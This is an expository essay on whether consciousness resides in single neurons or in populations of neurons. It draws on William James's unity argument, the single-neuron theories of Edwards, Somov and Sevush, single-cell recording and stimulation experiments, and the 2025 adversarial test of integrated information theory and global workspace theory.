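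Hanson expected cells to be easier to model than brains. He pointed out that models of the cells that first process sights and sounds are already fairly simple. The network studies of pyramidal cells offer some support for each side. Imitating one cell took a deep network of simple units, but a single unit with a memory could also do it.

The complexity argument usually rests on the idea that complexity always grows from neuron to mind. If a working model of a brain turned out to be simpler than a model of one of its cells, that idea would be wrong about function. It would be wrong about experience too only if experience depends on function alone.

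## The unity of experience and the theory that single neurons are conscious

Someone who listens to a friend while watching her face seems to have a single experience that includes both the voice and the face. This unity of experience is the basis of an objection to the view that neurons alone explain the mind. Suppose some neurons process the voice and others the face. If each group has only its own part of the experience, putting the parts side by side doesn't seem to produce anyone who has both.

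This argument from unity is nearly the opposite of the complexity argument, on which the mind is too complex for neurons to explain. Here the mind is too simple, because many cells could not make up a subject with no parts. Someone could consistently believe both, since a subject without parts might still have complicated experiences. But the argument from unity needs only an experience with two elements, such as one colour and one sound, and it would be just as strong if every neuron were more complex than any experience.

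### Twelve men and one sentence

The psychologist and philosopher William James gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James thought that a hundred feelings packed together would likewise remain separate and unchanged. If a feeling of the whole group appeared, he thought, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, which nobody could deduce from the others.

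James was attacking the "mind-stuff" theory, which held that mental states are made of smaller ones, as bodies are made of atoms. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had defended a version of it using musical notes. People hear taps separately when there are no more than about 16 a second, but faster taps sound like a continuous tone. Spencer concluded that the tone consists of many tiny feelings that have fused.

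James replied that the fusion could happen in the nerves, before there is any feeling. Slow electric shocks make a frog's muscle twitch once for each shock, while fast ones produce a single steady contraction. Brain cells might turn thousands of vibrations a second into one slow process in the same way, and the sensation of the tone would accompany that process as a whole. James also pointed out that cutting the connections between a person's hearing centre and the rest of the cortex separates the words they hear from the rest of their ideas. If feelings could fuse by themselves, cutting nerves should not prevent it.

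These replies relied on a general rule that things combine only by acting together on something else. Muscle fibres pull jointly because they are attached to the same tendon. Without that attachment, each fibre could contract as hard as before, but there would be no joint pull.

In a footnote, James accepted that a new conscious state can arise when the right brain events occur together, and denied only that this state is the sum of smaller ones. So he did not think he had ruled out a group of brain cells producing a unified experience. His example of the twelve men therefore counts against the idea that each neuron has a little experience and that these add up. People who think neurons alone explain the mind can still say that experience belongs to the population of neurons, and that no single neuron has any.

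The example also leaves out communication, which is most of what neurons do. If the men whispered their words along the row, the last man would know the whole sentence. The case is harder if the men translate the sentence together by passing messages, but none of them ever knows all of it. Most people would still say that nobody is conscious of the sentence, but James's example gives no reason for this beyond how obvious it seems.

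### James's search for a subject

If feelings do not add up, a unified experience must belong to something that has all of it. James considered several candidates.

James first considered whether an experience depends on the whole brain. He noted that damage to different regions takes away different parts of a person's understanding, which suggests that some thoughts require the whole brain to act together. But critics would ask why a thought should have no parts when both the brain's activity and whatever the person is thinking about have them. James considered another difficulty deeper. If only molecules are physically real, then "the entire brain" is just a name for how a huge number of them appear to an onlooker, and a real experience can't depend on such an appearance.

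That objection would also apply to a heart, which pumps blood whether or not anyone is looking. By James's own rule, the parts of a heart combine because they act together on the blood. Neurons also act together on muscles and on one another, so a brain can be a unit in the same sense. James would need to show that a conscious subject must be a unit in some stronger sense, which defenders of the neurons-alone view can deny.

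James next considered the theory that every brain cell has its own private consciousness, and that one central cell, which he called "pontifical", has the experience that the person thinks of as their own. All the other cells influence it, as muscle fibres all pull on one tendon. James objected that no cell has such a special position. He added that a cell is no more a unit than a brain is, because it consists of molecules, and molecules consist of atoms. The same reasoning leads to conscious atoms, which nobody could investigate.

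Without the central cell, the theory would leave every cell with its own consciousness and nothing to join them. Explaining a single mind as the sum of these consciousnesses would bring back the mind-stuff theory.

James's last candidate was a soul, which could respond to the state of the entire brain with experiences that are unified from the start. He called this the "line of least logical resistance". The main difficulty is understanding how a brain could affect a soul. James thought this fairly minor, because he found it just as mysterious how one physical thing affects another. But he accepted that a soul does not strictly explain anything, and that people know their conscious states directly and only infer a soul from them. He left the soul out of his psychology and assumed only that each total state of the brain goes with a state of consciousness.

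### Why a swarm seems unable to feel

A swarm of bees seems unable to feel any pain beyond what each bee feels. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this example in 1967, and Barnett (2008), in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, looked for the source of this impression.

Barnett started with a pair of people, Descartes and Hobbes. Both could be in pain, but it seems absurd that the pair could have a further pain of its own. Having only two members doesn't seem to be the reason, because the entire population of the world seems no better a candidate. Being made of people doesn't seem to be the reason either, because a pair of carrots or a pair of neurons also seems unable to feel. To test whether the two need to interact in the way that parts of a brain do, Barnett imagined shrinking Descartes and Hobbes and training each to do the work of one half of the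 mathematician Pierre de Fermat's brain. Fermat's body would behave normally, but the pair inside his skull still would not seem conscious. Making the pair into a structure doesn't help either, because if the two men arranged themselves into a throne, nobody would expect the throne to feel anything.

Finally, Barnett combined all these factors by considering an actual human body. He imagined seeing it through goggles so powerful that it looked like a galaxy of widely scattered particles. He thought that the body, seen this way, seems no more able to have experiences than a galaxy does. He concluded that people ordinarily conceive of a conscious being as something without parts, and that they can think of a body as conscious because it looks like one solid thing or because they imagine someone occupying it.

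Barnett argued that people who reject, on scientific grounds, the idea that conscious beings have no parts can't then rely on impressions that come from it. He did not claim that the idea is true. If there is good evidence that a brain is conscious, the impression is wrong about brains and is therefore weak evidence about swarms. The same applies to James's twelve men, if the example is convincing for the reason Barnett gives.

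He also used the idea to explain Huxley's comparison of consciousness to a genie. This explanation is less convincing, because it is just as hard to see why an electron, which has no parts as far as physicists know, would feel anything.

Barnett found it unlikely but not absurd that one neuron might feel nausea, yet absurd that a pair of neurons might. He thought this was because people overlook the parts of a neuron, while the word "pair" makes them think of parts. Finding one conscious neuron easier to accept than two therefore does not support the single-neuron theory.

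### Signals that meet in one cell

James considered two possibilities, that one special cell has the whole experience or that many cells have separate experiences. Sevush notes that James overlooked a third, that many cells each have the whole experience. Sevush and the biomedical scientist Jonathan Edwards reached this idea independently around 2000.

Edwards first set out his argument in *Is Consciousness Only a Property of Individual Cells?* (2005). It has three steps:

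1. The signals passing from neuron to neuron are not joined together, either physically or as information.
2. Signals can come together inside a single cell.
3. So an experience that combines colour, shape, sound and touch must belong to a single cell, not a group.

Since no particular neuron is likely to be the conscious one, Edwards suggested that every neuron has a version of the person's consciousness, or at least some form of sentience. He said this conclusion seems absurd but fits the evidence.

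In *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons*, Edwards and Somov (2023) defend the first step with James's rule that signals are together only if they act together on something. In the brain, this happens where thousands of synapses affect one dendritic tree. To respond to a red square and a blue triangle, but not to a blue square and a red triangle, a brain has to bring the right signals to the same cells. Edwards and Somov argue that joining signals anywhere else would have no effect, so evolution could not have favoured it and people could not report it.

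Edwards and Somov reject two common explanations of how the brain joins signals from different places. Some researchers believe that neurons in different places contribute to one experience by firing at the same time. Edwards and Somov reply that simultaneous spikes make a difference only to a cell that receives them together. Other researchers appeal to loops in which cells send signals back and forth. But if cell A affects B, B affects C and C affects A, Edwards and Somov conclude that these can't be one event, because they happen in sequence.

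On this theory a brain has thousands or perhaps millions of subjects, which seems to conflict with people's feeling of being a single subject. Edwards and Somov answer that each conscious cell would experience itself as the only one, because the brain has no means of representing that the same information is reaching other cells. On their account, the cells also would not disagree about what to do, because each would learn of the group's decision and take it to be its own.

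The case depends on whether an experience has to be a single physical event. A person hears a voice and sees a face over a period of time, and the resulting activity in many cells affects what the person says, does and remembers. Someone who holds the neurons-alone view can say that the voice and the face belong to one experience because they jointly affect all of this. Edwards and Somov would reply that this explains what the brain does, not who has the experience. If so, their argument relies, like James's, on the assumption that only an indivisible thing can have an experience.

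### Many cells with the same experience

Sevush's version focuses on experiences that people can describe in words, and places the neurons that have them in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the brain behind the forehead. This region receives signals related to sight, sound, touch, smell, emotion and memory, and it lies next to Broca's area, which helps produce speech. Sevush proposes that many pyramidal neurons there each receive the full range of these signals, and so each have the whole experience. In the journal version of the theory, these neurons are in layer 5, and the experience corresponds to a pattern of electrical activity in part of each neuron's upper dendrites.

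One neuron can do very little to control speech, so the theory also has to explain how conscious cells affect behaviour. In an early version, Sevush proposed that the cells receive similar inputs and send similar outputs, and so amplify one another. He compared them to a crowd watching fireworks, whose combined "ooh" can be heard from far away although each person's cannot. Adding the outputs would also cancel individual cells' mistakes, much as voting on each move eliminated individual blunders when thousands of people played the chess champion Garry Kasparov over the internet in 1999.

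If every cell sends the same message, however, thousands of cells can convey no more at any moment than one cell. Sevush accepted this and argued that complex messages build up over time, just as a long enough string of 1s and 0s can encode a Shakespeare play.

In the journal version, Sevush replaced this mechanism. The conscious cells still share a pattern of input, but each also receives other signals, so only some of them fire. The combination of cells that fire together then carries the content to the rest of the brain. This allows much richer output, but when a person describes a sunset, the description now depends on the firing pattern of a population, although many individual cells supposedly each experience the sunset. That makes it harder to say why the experience should belong to the cells and not to the population that produces the description.

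### Checking the numbers

Both versions of the theory require one cell to receive enough information for a whole experience. Sevush's estimate of 40 bits treats the 40 synapses that take part in an experience as fixed in advance. If any 40 of the cell's 40,000 could be the active ones, the number of possible patterns is:

40,000! ÷ (40! × 39,960!) ≈ 10¹³⁶

The exclamation mark means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to the number before it. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives about 450 bits, 11 times Sevush's figure.

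Edwards and Somov use an estimate by Barlow that an experience depends on about 1,000 signals. They add that a pyramidal cell can have up to 50,000 input channels and that the pattern of active and silent ones could matter. The same calculation gives the maximum information in their case:

| Assumption | Possible patterns | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| 40 particular synapses, each active or inactive | 2⁴⁰ | 40 bits |
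| Any 40 of 40,000 synapses active | about 10¹³⁶ | about 450 bits |
| 1,000 particular signals, each present or absent | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| Any 1,000 of 50,000 synapses active | about 10²¹²⁷ | about 7,100 bits |

The largest of these figures is far more than the 39 bits available to Sperling's participants after a brief flash, but less than the estimate of 25,000 bits for a visual frame. The number of inputs alone therefore does not rule out the theory. But these figures are only upper limits on what a cell could distinguish.

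Sevush also cites a calculation by Erhard Bieberich that a neuron could process 5 megabytes a second. If 5,000 synapses each deliver a byte 50 times a second, the total is 0.25 megabytes. The early version of Sevush's paper reaches 5 by multiplying by a "compression factor" of 20. The journal version omits this factor but keeps the result. A byte (8 bits) per spike is also generous, because Sevush himself cites measurements of 1 to 3 bits.

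Sevush also makes a mistake in calculating the output. He considers 100 conscious cells, half of which fire, and says this can happen in about 4 × 10¹² ways. The correct number is about 10²⁹, or 96 bits, which is more than enough to pass on his original 40 bits but not the 450 bits in the table. Passing on 450 bits would take about 460 cells with half of them firing. That is still a tiny population, so neither mistake is a serious problem for the theory.

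Edwards and Somov also reverse the complexity argument, using it against the view that groups of neurons have experiences. They say that 1,000 signals is about the right amount for an experience, that the input to more than one cell starts to look too complex, and that the input to more than 100 cells certainly would be. But a population can receive more information than the person experiences, and Edwards and Somov themselves say that the brain processes vast amounts of information unconsciously.

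### A cell has parts too

James's objection to the pontifical cell also applies to thousands of conscious cells. A dendritic tree has many branches, which receive different signals. If separate things cannot share an experience, it is unclear how separate branches can.

Sevush accepts that moving consciousness from the brain to the cell only changes where the problem arises. He speculates that quantum entanglement could link events across several dendritic branches into one indivisible event. Physicists cannot fully describe entangled particles by describing each one separately. Sevush thinks entanglement is more plausible across part of one cell than across a whole brain, but he calls showing that it happens a serious challenge.

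Edwards and Somov propose that the thing having the experience is something like a sound wave in the cell's internal skeleton, which includes protein tubes called microtubules. Physicists can treat such a vibration as a single unit even though it extends through many atoms. On this proposal, the vibration experiences the voltages at the synapses. Edwards and Somov say they are speculating that suitable vibrations exist in dendrites.

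Several researchers published signed reviews of their paper in 2023. Irwin objected that all neurons have microtubules, so their presence can't explain why some cells are conscious and others are not. He added that there is no credible evidence that microtubules directly affect a neuron's electrical activity. Erazo Toscano (2023) complained that the quantum claims lacked references and that the paper did not explain how they supported the idea that single neurons are conscious.

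The problem of parts seems to remove the theory's main advantage. If many atoms in a cell can share one experience because they take part in a common pattern, many neurons might be able to do the same. If the atoms cannot share one experience, a whole neuron is too big to be conscious, and the subject must be something smaller that nobody has found.

### What one cell receives

No one has found a cell that receives everything a person experiences. Smith, in a review of Edwards and Somov, pointed out that the brain processes sight, sound and touch in largely separate streams, and asked whether a visual neuron would be conscious but have no sense of touch. He thought that the streams combine in specific ways without all arriving at one place. Sevush would agree about most visual neurons, which is why he locates the whole experience in the prefrontal cortex. He cites recordings of cells there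 that respond to combinations of sight, sound and touch. Responding to three senses is much less than receiving a whole experience, which includes memories and feelings, and Sevush says that only further experiments can show whether any cell receives all of that.

Irwin also objected that Edwards and Somov do not say how much of a scene one cell could experience, and that a brain would run out of cells if each possible scene needed its own. This would defeat a theory in which each neuron always stands for the same thing. But in Sevush's theory, a cell's experience changes with its inputs, so the number of cells does not limit the number of scenes.

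Erazo Toscano argued that the theory is hard to reconcile with Alzheimer's disease, because a patient may have no symptoms until the disease has destroyed much of the brain. But if thousands of cells have copies of the same experience, losing some should make little difference. Evidence from patients who lose particular regions is harder for the theory to explain. Sevush predicts that a person who lost the entire left lateral prefrontal cortex, and nothing else, would have no experiences they could put into words. Known patients have either kept some of this region or lost much more of the brain, so no case has clearly tested this prediction.

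A related objection is that the theory implies far more consciousness than anyone has evidence for. Sevush assumes that every neuron is conscious, but that most have only simple experiences and cannot affect what a person says. A neuron that helps regulate body temperature, for example, would have simple experiences that nobody could ever detect. This comes close to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, and Sevush's quantum speculation is fully panpsychist.

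In a review of Edwards and Somov, Ambron objected that they do not identify which neurons are conscious, and argued that the brain integrates information only when thousands of neurons fire together. Edwards and Somov's reply to theories of simultaneous firing also applies to Ambron's claim, since the spikes still have to arrive somewhere to have a joint effect. But a neuron that receives them must also act with others to have much effect on behaviour, so James's rule does not favour the single cell over the population.

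In a review of Edwards and Somov, Stone asked what a person would be on their theory. Edwards had described a person as a "self-story" that a colony of cells tells to itself. Stone objected that a story weighs nothing, whereas he weighs 160 pounds, and that the subjects of experience would be better candidates for persons, in which case he would consist of millions of people. He also asked how one neuron could grasp a difficult mathematical proof, as the logician Kurt Gödel did. A defender could say that other cells work out the proof and the conscious cell receives only the result. But understanding a proof takes more than being told that it works, and the theory would have to explain how a cell's inputs could convey the rest.

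Even finding cells that receive the full range of signals would not settle whether single neurons are conscious. Sevush thinks such cells would be hard to explain if consciousness belongs to networks. But a brain could make decisions using cells that combine many kinds of information, whether or not those cells are conscious. Johansson and Folgerø, in a review of Edwards and Somov, asked for predictions that would distinguish the single-neuron theory from its rivals, such as the theory that information becomes conscious when it is available across much of the brain.

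### Whether experience is as unified as it seems

Both James's argument and the single-neuron theory start from the idea that experience is unified. The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied this in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and, according to Sevush, considered the apparent unity an illusion. Dennett held that various parts of the brain work on "multiple drafts" of what is happening, with no single place where everything comes together. If he was right, a person's behaviour has to be coordinated, but there need not be anyone who experiences the voice, the face and everything else at once.

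An obvious reply is that an illusion of unity is itself an experience, and needs a subject to whom things seem unified. Dennett's supporters can answer that a person only has to judge that their experience is unified, and can do so without all its contents coming together. People may make this mistake in the same way that they come to think they see everything sharply, which Zheng and Meister attribute to their finding detail wherever they look. Someone who wonders whether a sound and a colour belong to the same experience has to attend to both, and that attention might bring them together.

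Edwards and Somov accept part of Dennett's view. They accept that each experience combines many elements, but reject the claim that a brain has only one experience at a time. They treat each of Dennett's drafts as the version of events that one cell receives.

There is some evidence against assuming that each brain has only one experience. Surgeons have treated some patients by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves, and afterwards the halves can behave as if each were separately conscious. In 1973 the philosopher Roland Puccetti proposed that everyone has two streams of consciousness even before such an operation, so the surgery would only reveal an existing division. But the operation might instead create the division by cutting the connections that had kept the two halves part of one experience. The patients' behaviour does not show which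 view is right.

Sevush thinks the question of whether experience is unified can't be settled until researchers understand introspection, the process by which people observe their own minds. If each element of an experience belongs to a different neuron and the elements never combine, the single-neuron theory becomes trivial, because there is no unity for it to explain. Experience might also come in fragments that each combine a few elements. A single neuron could then have one fragment without receiving everything the person sees, hears and feels. That would remove the theory's main anatomical difficulty, but it would contradict the theory's original claim that a single neuron has the whole experience.

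## What recordings and stimulation show about single neurons and populations

In 1972, Horace Barlow argued that single neurons should explain perception. He proposed that a percept corresponds to strong activity in a small number of high-level neurons, several processing stages away from the eye or ear, and not that each experience has its own cell. Each neuron would stand for something about as complicated as the meaning of a word, so seeing a scene would take a combination of neurons, as describing it takes several words. Barlow compared these neurons to cardinals, in contrast to the single "pontifical" cell that James had considered.

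According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientists Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin suggested in the 1960s that a single cell, or a small group of cells, might respond to a particular familiar thing. Lettvin's example was a person's grandmother, and neuroscientists still call the idea the "grandmother cell".

Most neuroscientists moved instead towards studying populations of neurons. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, describe a long-standing belief that one neuron's role in a population's activity is "vanishingly small". One reason to study populations is that a single cell's firing is ambiguous. Suppose a cell fires fastest for a vertical line and more slowly for lines that tilt either way. A moderate firing rate could mean a line tilting left, a line tilting right or a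 faint vertical line. Comparing the cell with others that respond best to different tilts removes most of the ambiguity.

What a cell's firing represents also depends on how the rest of the brain uses it. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* makes this point about cells in the visual cortex that fire when an animal sees an edge. Such a cell represents edges only if other parts of the brain respond to its firing, and they might instead respond to a pattern across many cells or to the timing of the first spikes. Recording can show which cells are active during an experience, but finding out whether the brain uses a cell's activity requires changing that activity.

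### Cells that fire according to what a monkey sees

When a person's two eyes view different images, such as stripes tilting left and stripes tilting right, the person usually sees one image for a few seconds, then the other, and so on, although neither image changes. This is called binocular rivalry. A neuron whose firing changes with each switch is responding to more than the images.

In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, Leopold and Logothetis (1996) trained two monkeys to press levers to report which way the stripes tilted. To check that the monkeys were reporting what they saw, the researchers sometimes replaced one image so that both eyes saw the same stripes, and the monkeys responded correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. The lengths of the monkeys' alternating reports also followed the same statistical pattern as people's.

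The researchers recorded from 101 neurons. In areas V1 and V2, the first stages of visual processing in the cortex, only 6 of 33 cells changed their firing with what the monkey reported seeing. In V4, a later stage, 26 of 68 did. Twelve of those 26 fired most when the monkey saw the stripes the cell normally responded to best, and six fired most when those stripes were invisible. The other eight had shown no preference for either tilt when both eyes saw the same stripes.

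The proportion of cells that fire according to what a monkey reports seeing is much higher further along the visual pathway. *Single units and conscious vision* (Logothetis, 1998) describes recordings from the inferior temporal cortex and a neighbouring region, where many cells respond to whole objects or faces. Monkeys learned to pull one lever for a sunburst pattern, another for pictures such as faces and animals, and neither when the two images blended. About 90 per cent of the cells fired according to what the monkey reported seeing, and none fired only while its image was invisible.

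These results show that a neuron's response to an image is not enough for an experience of it. About 80 per cent of the cells in V1 and V2 were unaffected by whether the monkey saw the image, and many visual cells respond to images even in an anaesthetised animal. The results also do not identify one special cell. Activity in most of the temporal cells tested changed with what the monkey saw, and Leopold and Logothetis suspect that the competition is between representations that each involve many neurons in several areas.

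But firing that matches a percept need not produce it. Logothetis could not tell whether the few matching cells in the early areas helped to produce perception or only reflected a choice the brain had made elsewhere between the images. He thought the temporal cells might be the physical correlate of conscious perception. This is a claim about correlation, and it relies on the monkeys' use of the levers as evidence of what they experienced.

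### Human cells that respond to one person

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin. This lets researchers record from single cells in people who can say what they see. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that respond to very different pictures of the same person or thing. According to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, one cell fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Some of these cells also respond to a person's written or spoken name, so researchers call them concept cells.

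The Aniston cell only partly fits the idea of a grandmother cell. It also fired for a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, and it did not fire for pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, her husband at the time.

The researchers also probably had not found the only cell that responds to Aniston. A later study of such patients recorded 2,735 neurons in 40 sessions, or about 68 per session. If a region had 100 million neurons and only one responded to Aniston, the chance of recording it in one such session would be less than one in a million. Finding a cell that responds to one of a few dozen famous people suggests that many cells respond to each person, and that each cell probably responds to several things the researchers did not test.

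In *Human single-neuron responses at the threshold of conscious recognition*, Quian Quiroga, Mukamel and colleagues studied these cells by showing patients pictures very briefly, each followed by another image that interfered with processing, so that patients recognised the same picture on some occasions but not others. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that the cells fired when the patient recognised the picture and stayed silent when the patient did not, even though the picture and its duration were identical.

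However, the same review argues that this does not mean the medial temporal lobe takes part in conscious seeing, since damage there impairs memory but leaves vision largely intact. The cells may instead register that a person is aware of a particular concept, so that the person can later remember having seen the picture. The timing fits this explanation. *Timing of Single-Neuron and Local Field Potential Responses* (Rey, Fried and Quian Quiroga, 2014) puts the start of the response at about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears, much later than direct signals from the inferior temporal cortex would arrive.

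These cells sometimes respond even when a person misses a picture. In an experiment that showed patients a different image to each eye, about two-thirds of the cells that responded to particular pictures fired according to what the patient saw, and none responded to a picture the patient could not see. Other experiments used the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream of pictures. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings inside the human skull, reports that many medial temporal cells still responded to pictures missed in this way, but more weakly and later. The researchers who ran the attentional blink study concluded that conscious experience depends on precise patterns of spikes, not on whether cells are simply active or inactive. The review suggests that distracting someone may leave more unconscious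 processing intact than other ways of hiding a picture.

The review identified only two studies of how single human neurons outside the medial temporal lobe respond when people consciously see something. One used a grid of tiny electrodes on the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area towards the back of the brain. Most human evidence from single cells therefore comes from the medial temporal lobe, which people may not need in order to see. Some of the recorded activity may also help to bring about an experience without being part of it. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* (Gelbard-Sagiv, Mudrik and colleagues, 2018) reported changes in single cells before the percept appeared.

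### Making one cell fire

*What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* (Brecht, 2009) describes experiments that changed the activity of one cell in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Brecht's group first trained rats to lick when they detected electrical pulses that stimulated many cells at once, and gradually weakened the pulses. The group then mixed in trials that made a single neuron fire about 14 spikes, and trials with no stimulation.

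The rats licked more often when the researchers stimulated one cell than when they stimulated none. On average, stimulating one cell produced an extra lick in only about 5 per cent of trials, but some cells had a much stronger effect. Cells that were probably inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects than excitatory ones. The rats' reaction times were long and variable.

Single cells can affect movement too. When the group stimulated one cell in the motor cortex, the rat made a long series of small, slow movements with several whiskers. Adding spikes hardly changed the size of the movements, but changing the spike frequency altered both the size and direction of the movements. In the facial nucleus, the brainstem cells that control the whisker muscles, each spike caused a brief twitch, usually of a single whisker.

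These experiments show that a single cortical neuron can make a difference, but they do not show that a rat's experience is located in the stimulated cell. The stimulation quickly affects other cells, so many neurons have responded by the time a rat licks. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments, mostly in anaesthetised animals, in which strongly stimulating one excitatory cell in the upper cortex activated about 2 per cent of nearby excitatory cells and 30 per cent of nearby inhibitory ones.

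A single neuron can also tip a decision without representing everything the decision is about. One neuron could make a rat lick when the activity of other neurons has already brought its brain close to the threshold for licking. The lick also does not show what the rat felt. The rat may have felt a touch on a whisker or something vaguer, or it may have felt nothing and responded as people with blindsight seem to do.

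*A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* shows how a population of neurons could produce such results without any special cell. In the model, stimulating one neuron slightly changes the network's activity, and a detector responds to the change. The model reproduces the finding that an animal's chance of responding depends little on the strength or duration of a steady stimulus, but strongly on whether the stimulus is regular or irregular.

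Still, Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong activity in one cell highly sensitive to whisker touch can help an animal detect a real touch. They suggest that the brain gives extra weight to inhibitory cells and to deep-layer cells that respond strongly to touch. This partly supports Barlow, because it means a few cells can matter much more than the average cell.

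### How few cells a mouse can detect

Dalgleish and colleagues tested how many cells have to fire before a mouse notices. They gave neurons in the whisker area a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could make chosen cells fire, and a second protein that showed which cells were active. Mice learned to lick for sugar water when they detected light that activated a large, unselected group of cells. The researchers then activated chosen groups, from 200 target cells down to five. On some trials they activated none, to measure how often the mice licked by chance.

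The laser did not activate every target, so the researchers counted the cells that responded. Using data from six mice, they fitted a curve relating the number of active cells to the probability of a lick. Detection began at about 14 cells, reached the halfway point at about 22 and was close to its maximum at about 37. Each active cell fired about ten times, so 14 cells produced about 140 spikes.

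The curve also shows that one cell's effect depends on how many others are active. Near the halfway point, each extra cell raised the chance of a lick by about 5 percentage points, but with only a few cells active, an extra one made almost no difference. An estimate of a single neuron's contribution is therefore meaningless without a description of what the other neurons are doing.

Dalgleish and colleagues give several reasons why their mice needed more cells than Brecht's rats. The single-cell experiments mostly stimulated neurons in layer 5, which sends much of the cortex's output, while the mouse experiments stimulated cells in layers 2 and 3. The species and training also differed, and in the rats the strongest effects came mainly from inhibitory cells.

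The results support sparse coding, the idea that the brain represents things with small numbers of active cells. But the team chose cells because they contained the light-sensitive protein, so the 14 cells did not have to represent anything in particular. With practice, mice detected small groups more often, and they improved by about the same amount whether the researchers stimulated the same cells each day or different ones. The mice seem to have learned to use a small change in cortical activity, whichever cells produced it.

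Fourteen is the number of extra cells that had to fire in a brain that was already awake and trained for the task, not the number of neurons a mouse needs for an experience. The neurons around the targets mostly responded with more inhibition, which grew as the researchers activated more targets. The researchers did not record the other brain areas that turned the signal into a lick, and the neural correlate of whatever the mouse experienced could include any of those areas.

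### Why counting neurons is not enough

The number of neurons in a brain region doesn't seem to determine how much the region contributes to experience. The cerebellum has an estimated 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet it seems to add little to experience. People who lose much of it, or are born with almost none of it, have trouble with balance, coordination and speech, and often with some kinds of thinking, but they still see colours, hear voices and feel pain.

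Simple neurons don't explain the cerebellum's small contribution to experience either. Besides granule cells, the cerebellum has Purkinje cells, which have some of the most elaborate dendrites in the brain and can each receive more than 100,000 inputs. If experience depended on the complexity of individual neurons, Purkinje cells should contribute a lot to it.

A supporter of the single-neuron theory could reply that cerebellar cells have experiences nobody can report, but no experiment supports this. Evidence from people with brain damage suggests that some arrangements of neurons contribute much more than others to the experiences a person can describe. This is a problem for the idea that consciousness depends only on the number of neurons, but not for the view that neurons alone explain the mind.

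### Two theories about populations

The global neuronal workspace theory, developed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, holds that specialised groups of neurons do most of the brain's work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it is available to many of these groups at once, so that a person can talk about it, remember it or use it to make a plan. Folgerø and Johansson, in *Review of The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons*, quote Changeux's account of the cells responsible. These are pyramidal neurons with long axons, and they are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex and in parts of the parietal, temporal and cingulate cortex. When a signal is strong enough, these cells amplify it and spread it widely, which the theory's supporters call ignition. A faint word on a screen might activate visual areas without igniting the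 workspace, so the person would not consciously see it.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and derives from them what a conscious physical system must be like. Its parts must affect one another in a way that cannot be divided without loss. The theory measures this with a quantity called phi. To calculate phi, researchers consider every way of cutting the system's connections and find the cut that least changes how the system affects itself. Phi is the size of that change. If neuron A sends signals to B but B sends none back, cutting the influence of B on A changes nothing, so phi is zero. According to Albantakis, who works on the theory, the cerebellum does not contribute to experience for the same reason, since it consists largely of separate modules through which signals pass mostly in one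 direction. The theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects in the system where phi is highest, probably in the back of the cortex. The calculation grows so quickly with the size of the system that researchers can do it exactly only for very small networks, and the perturbational complexity index is at best a rough practical substitute.

Both theories attribute experience to populations, but they disagree about which population matters and what it does.

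### The 2025 test

The Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of each theory and researchers committed to neither, agreed on predictions and on what would count as failure before seeing the results. Researchers who were neutral between the theories collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the outcome in *Nature*. The main predictions were:

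| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | The prefrontal cortex must carry this information |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal activity rises briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears |
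| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Areas that respond to faces or objects synchronise with early visual areas for as long as the image is visible | The same face and object areas synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex |

Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, which track blood flow, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Everyone viewed clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and had to spot particular targets, such as a certain face. Most images were not targets, so the researchers could study brain activity when people saw an image without having to respond.

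The researchers trained computer programs to work out from brain activity what a person was seeing. With data from electrodes at the back of the cortex, a program could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 70 per cent for prefrontal electrodes and 50 per cent for guessing. Programs could also tell from the back of the cortex whether a face was turned left, turned right or facing forwards, but not from prefrontal electrodes or functional MRI. With MEG, accuracy was 35 per cent, barely better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and the signal may have leaked from areas further back. Adding prefrontal activity never improved the programs' accuracy. People could see which way the faces were turned, so these results are a problem for the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences.

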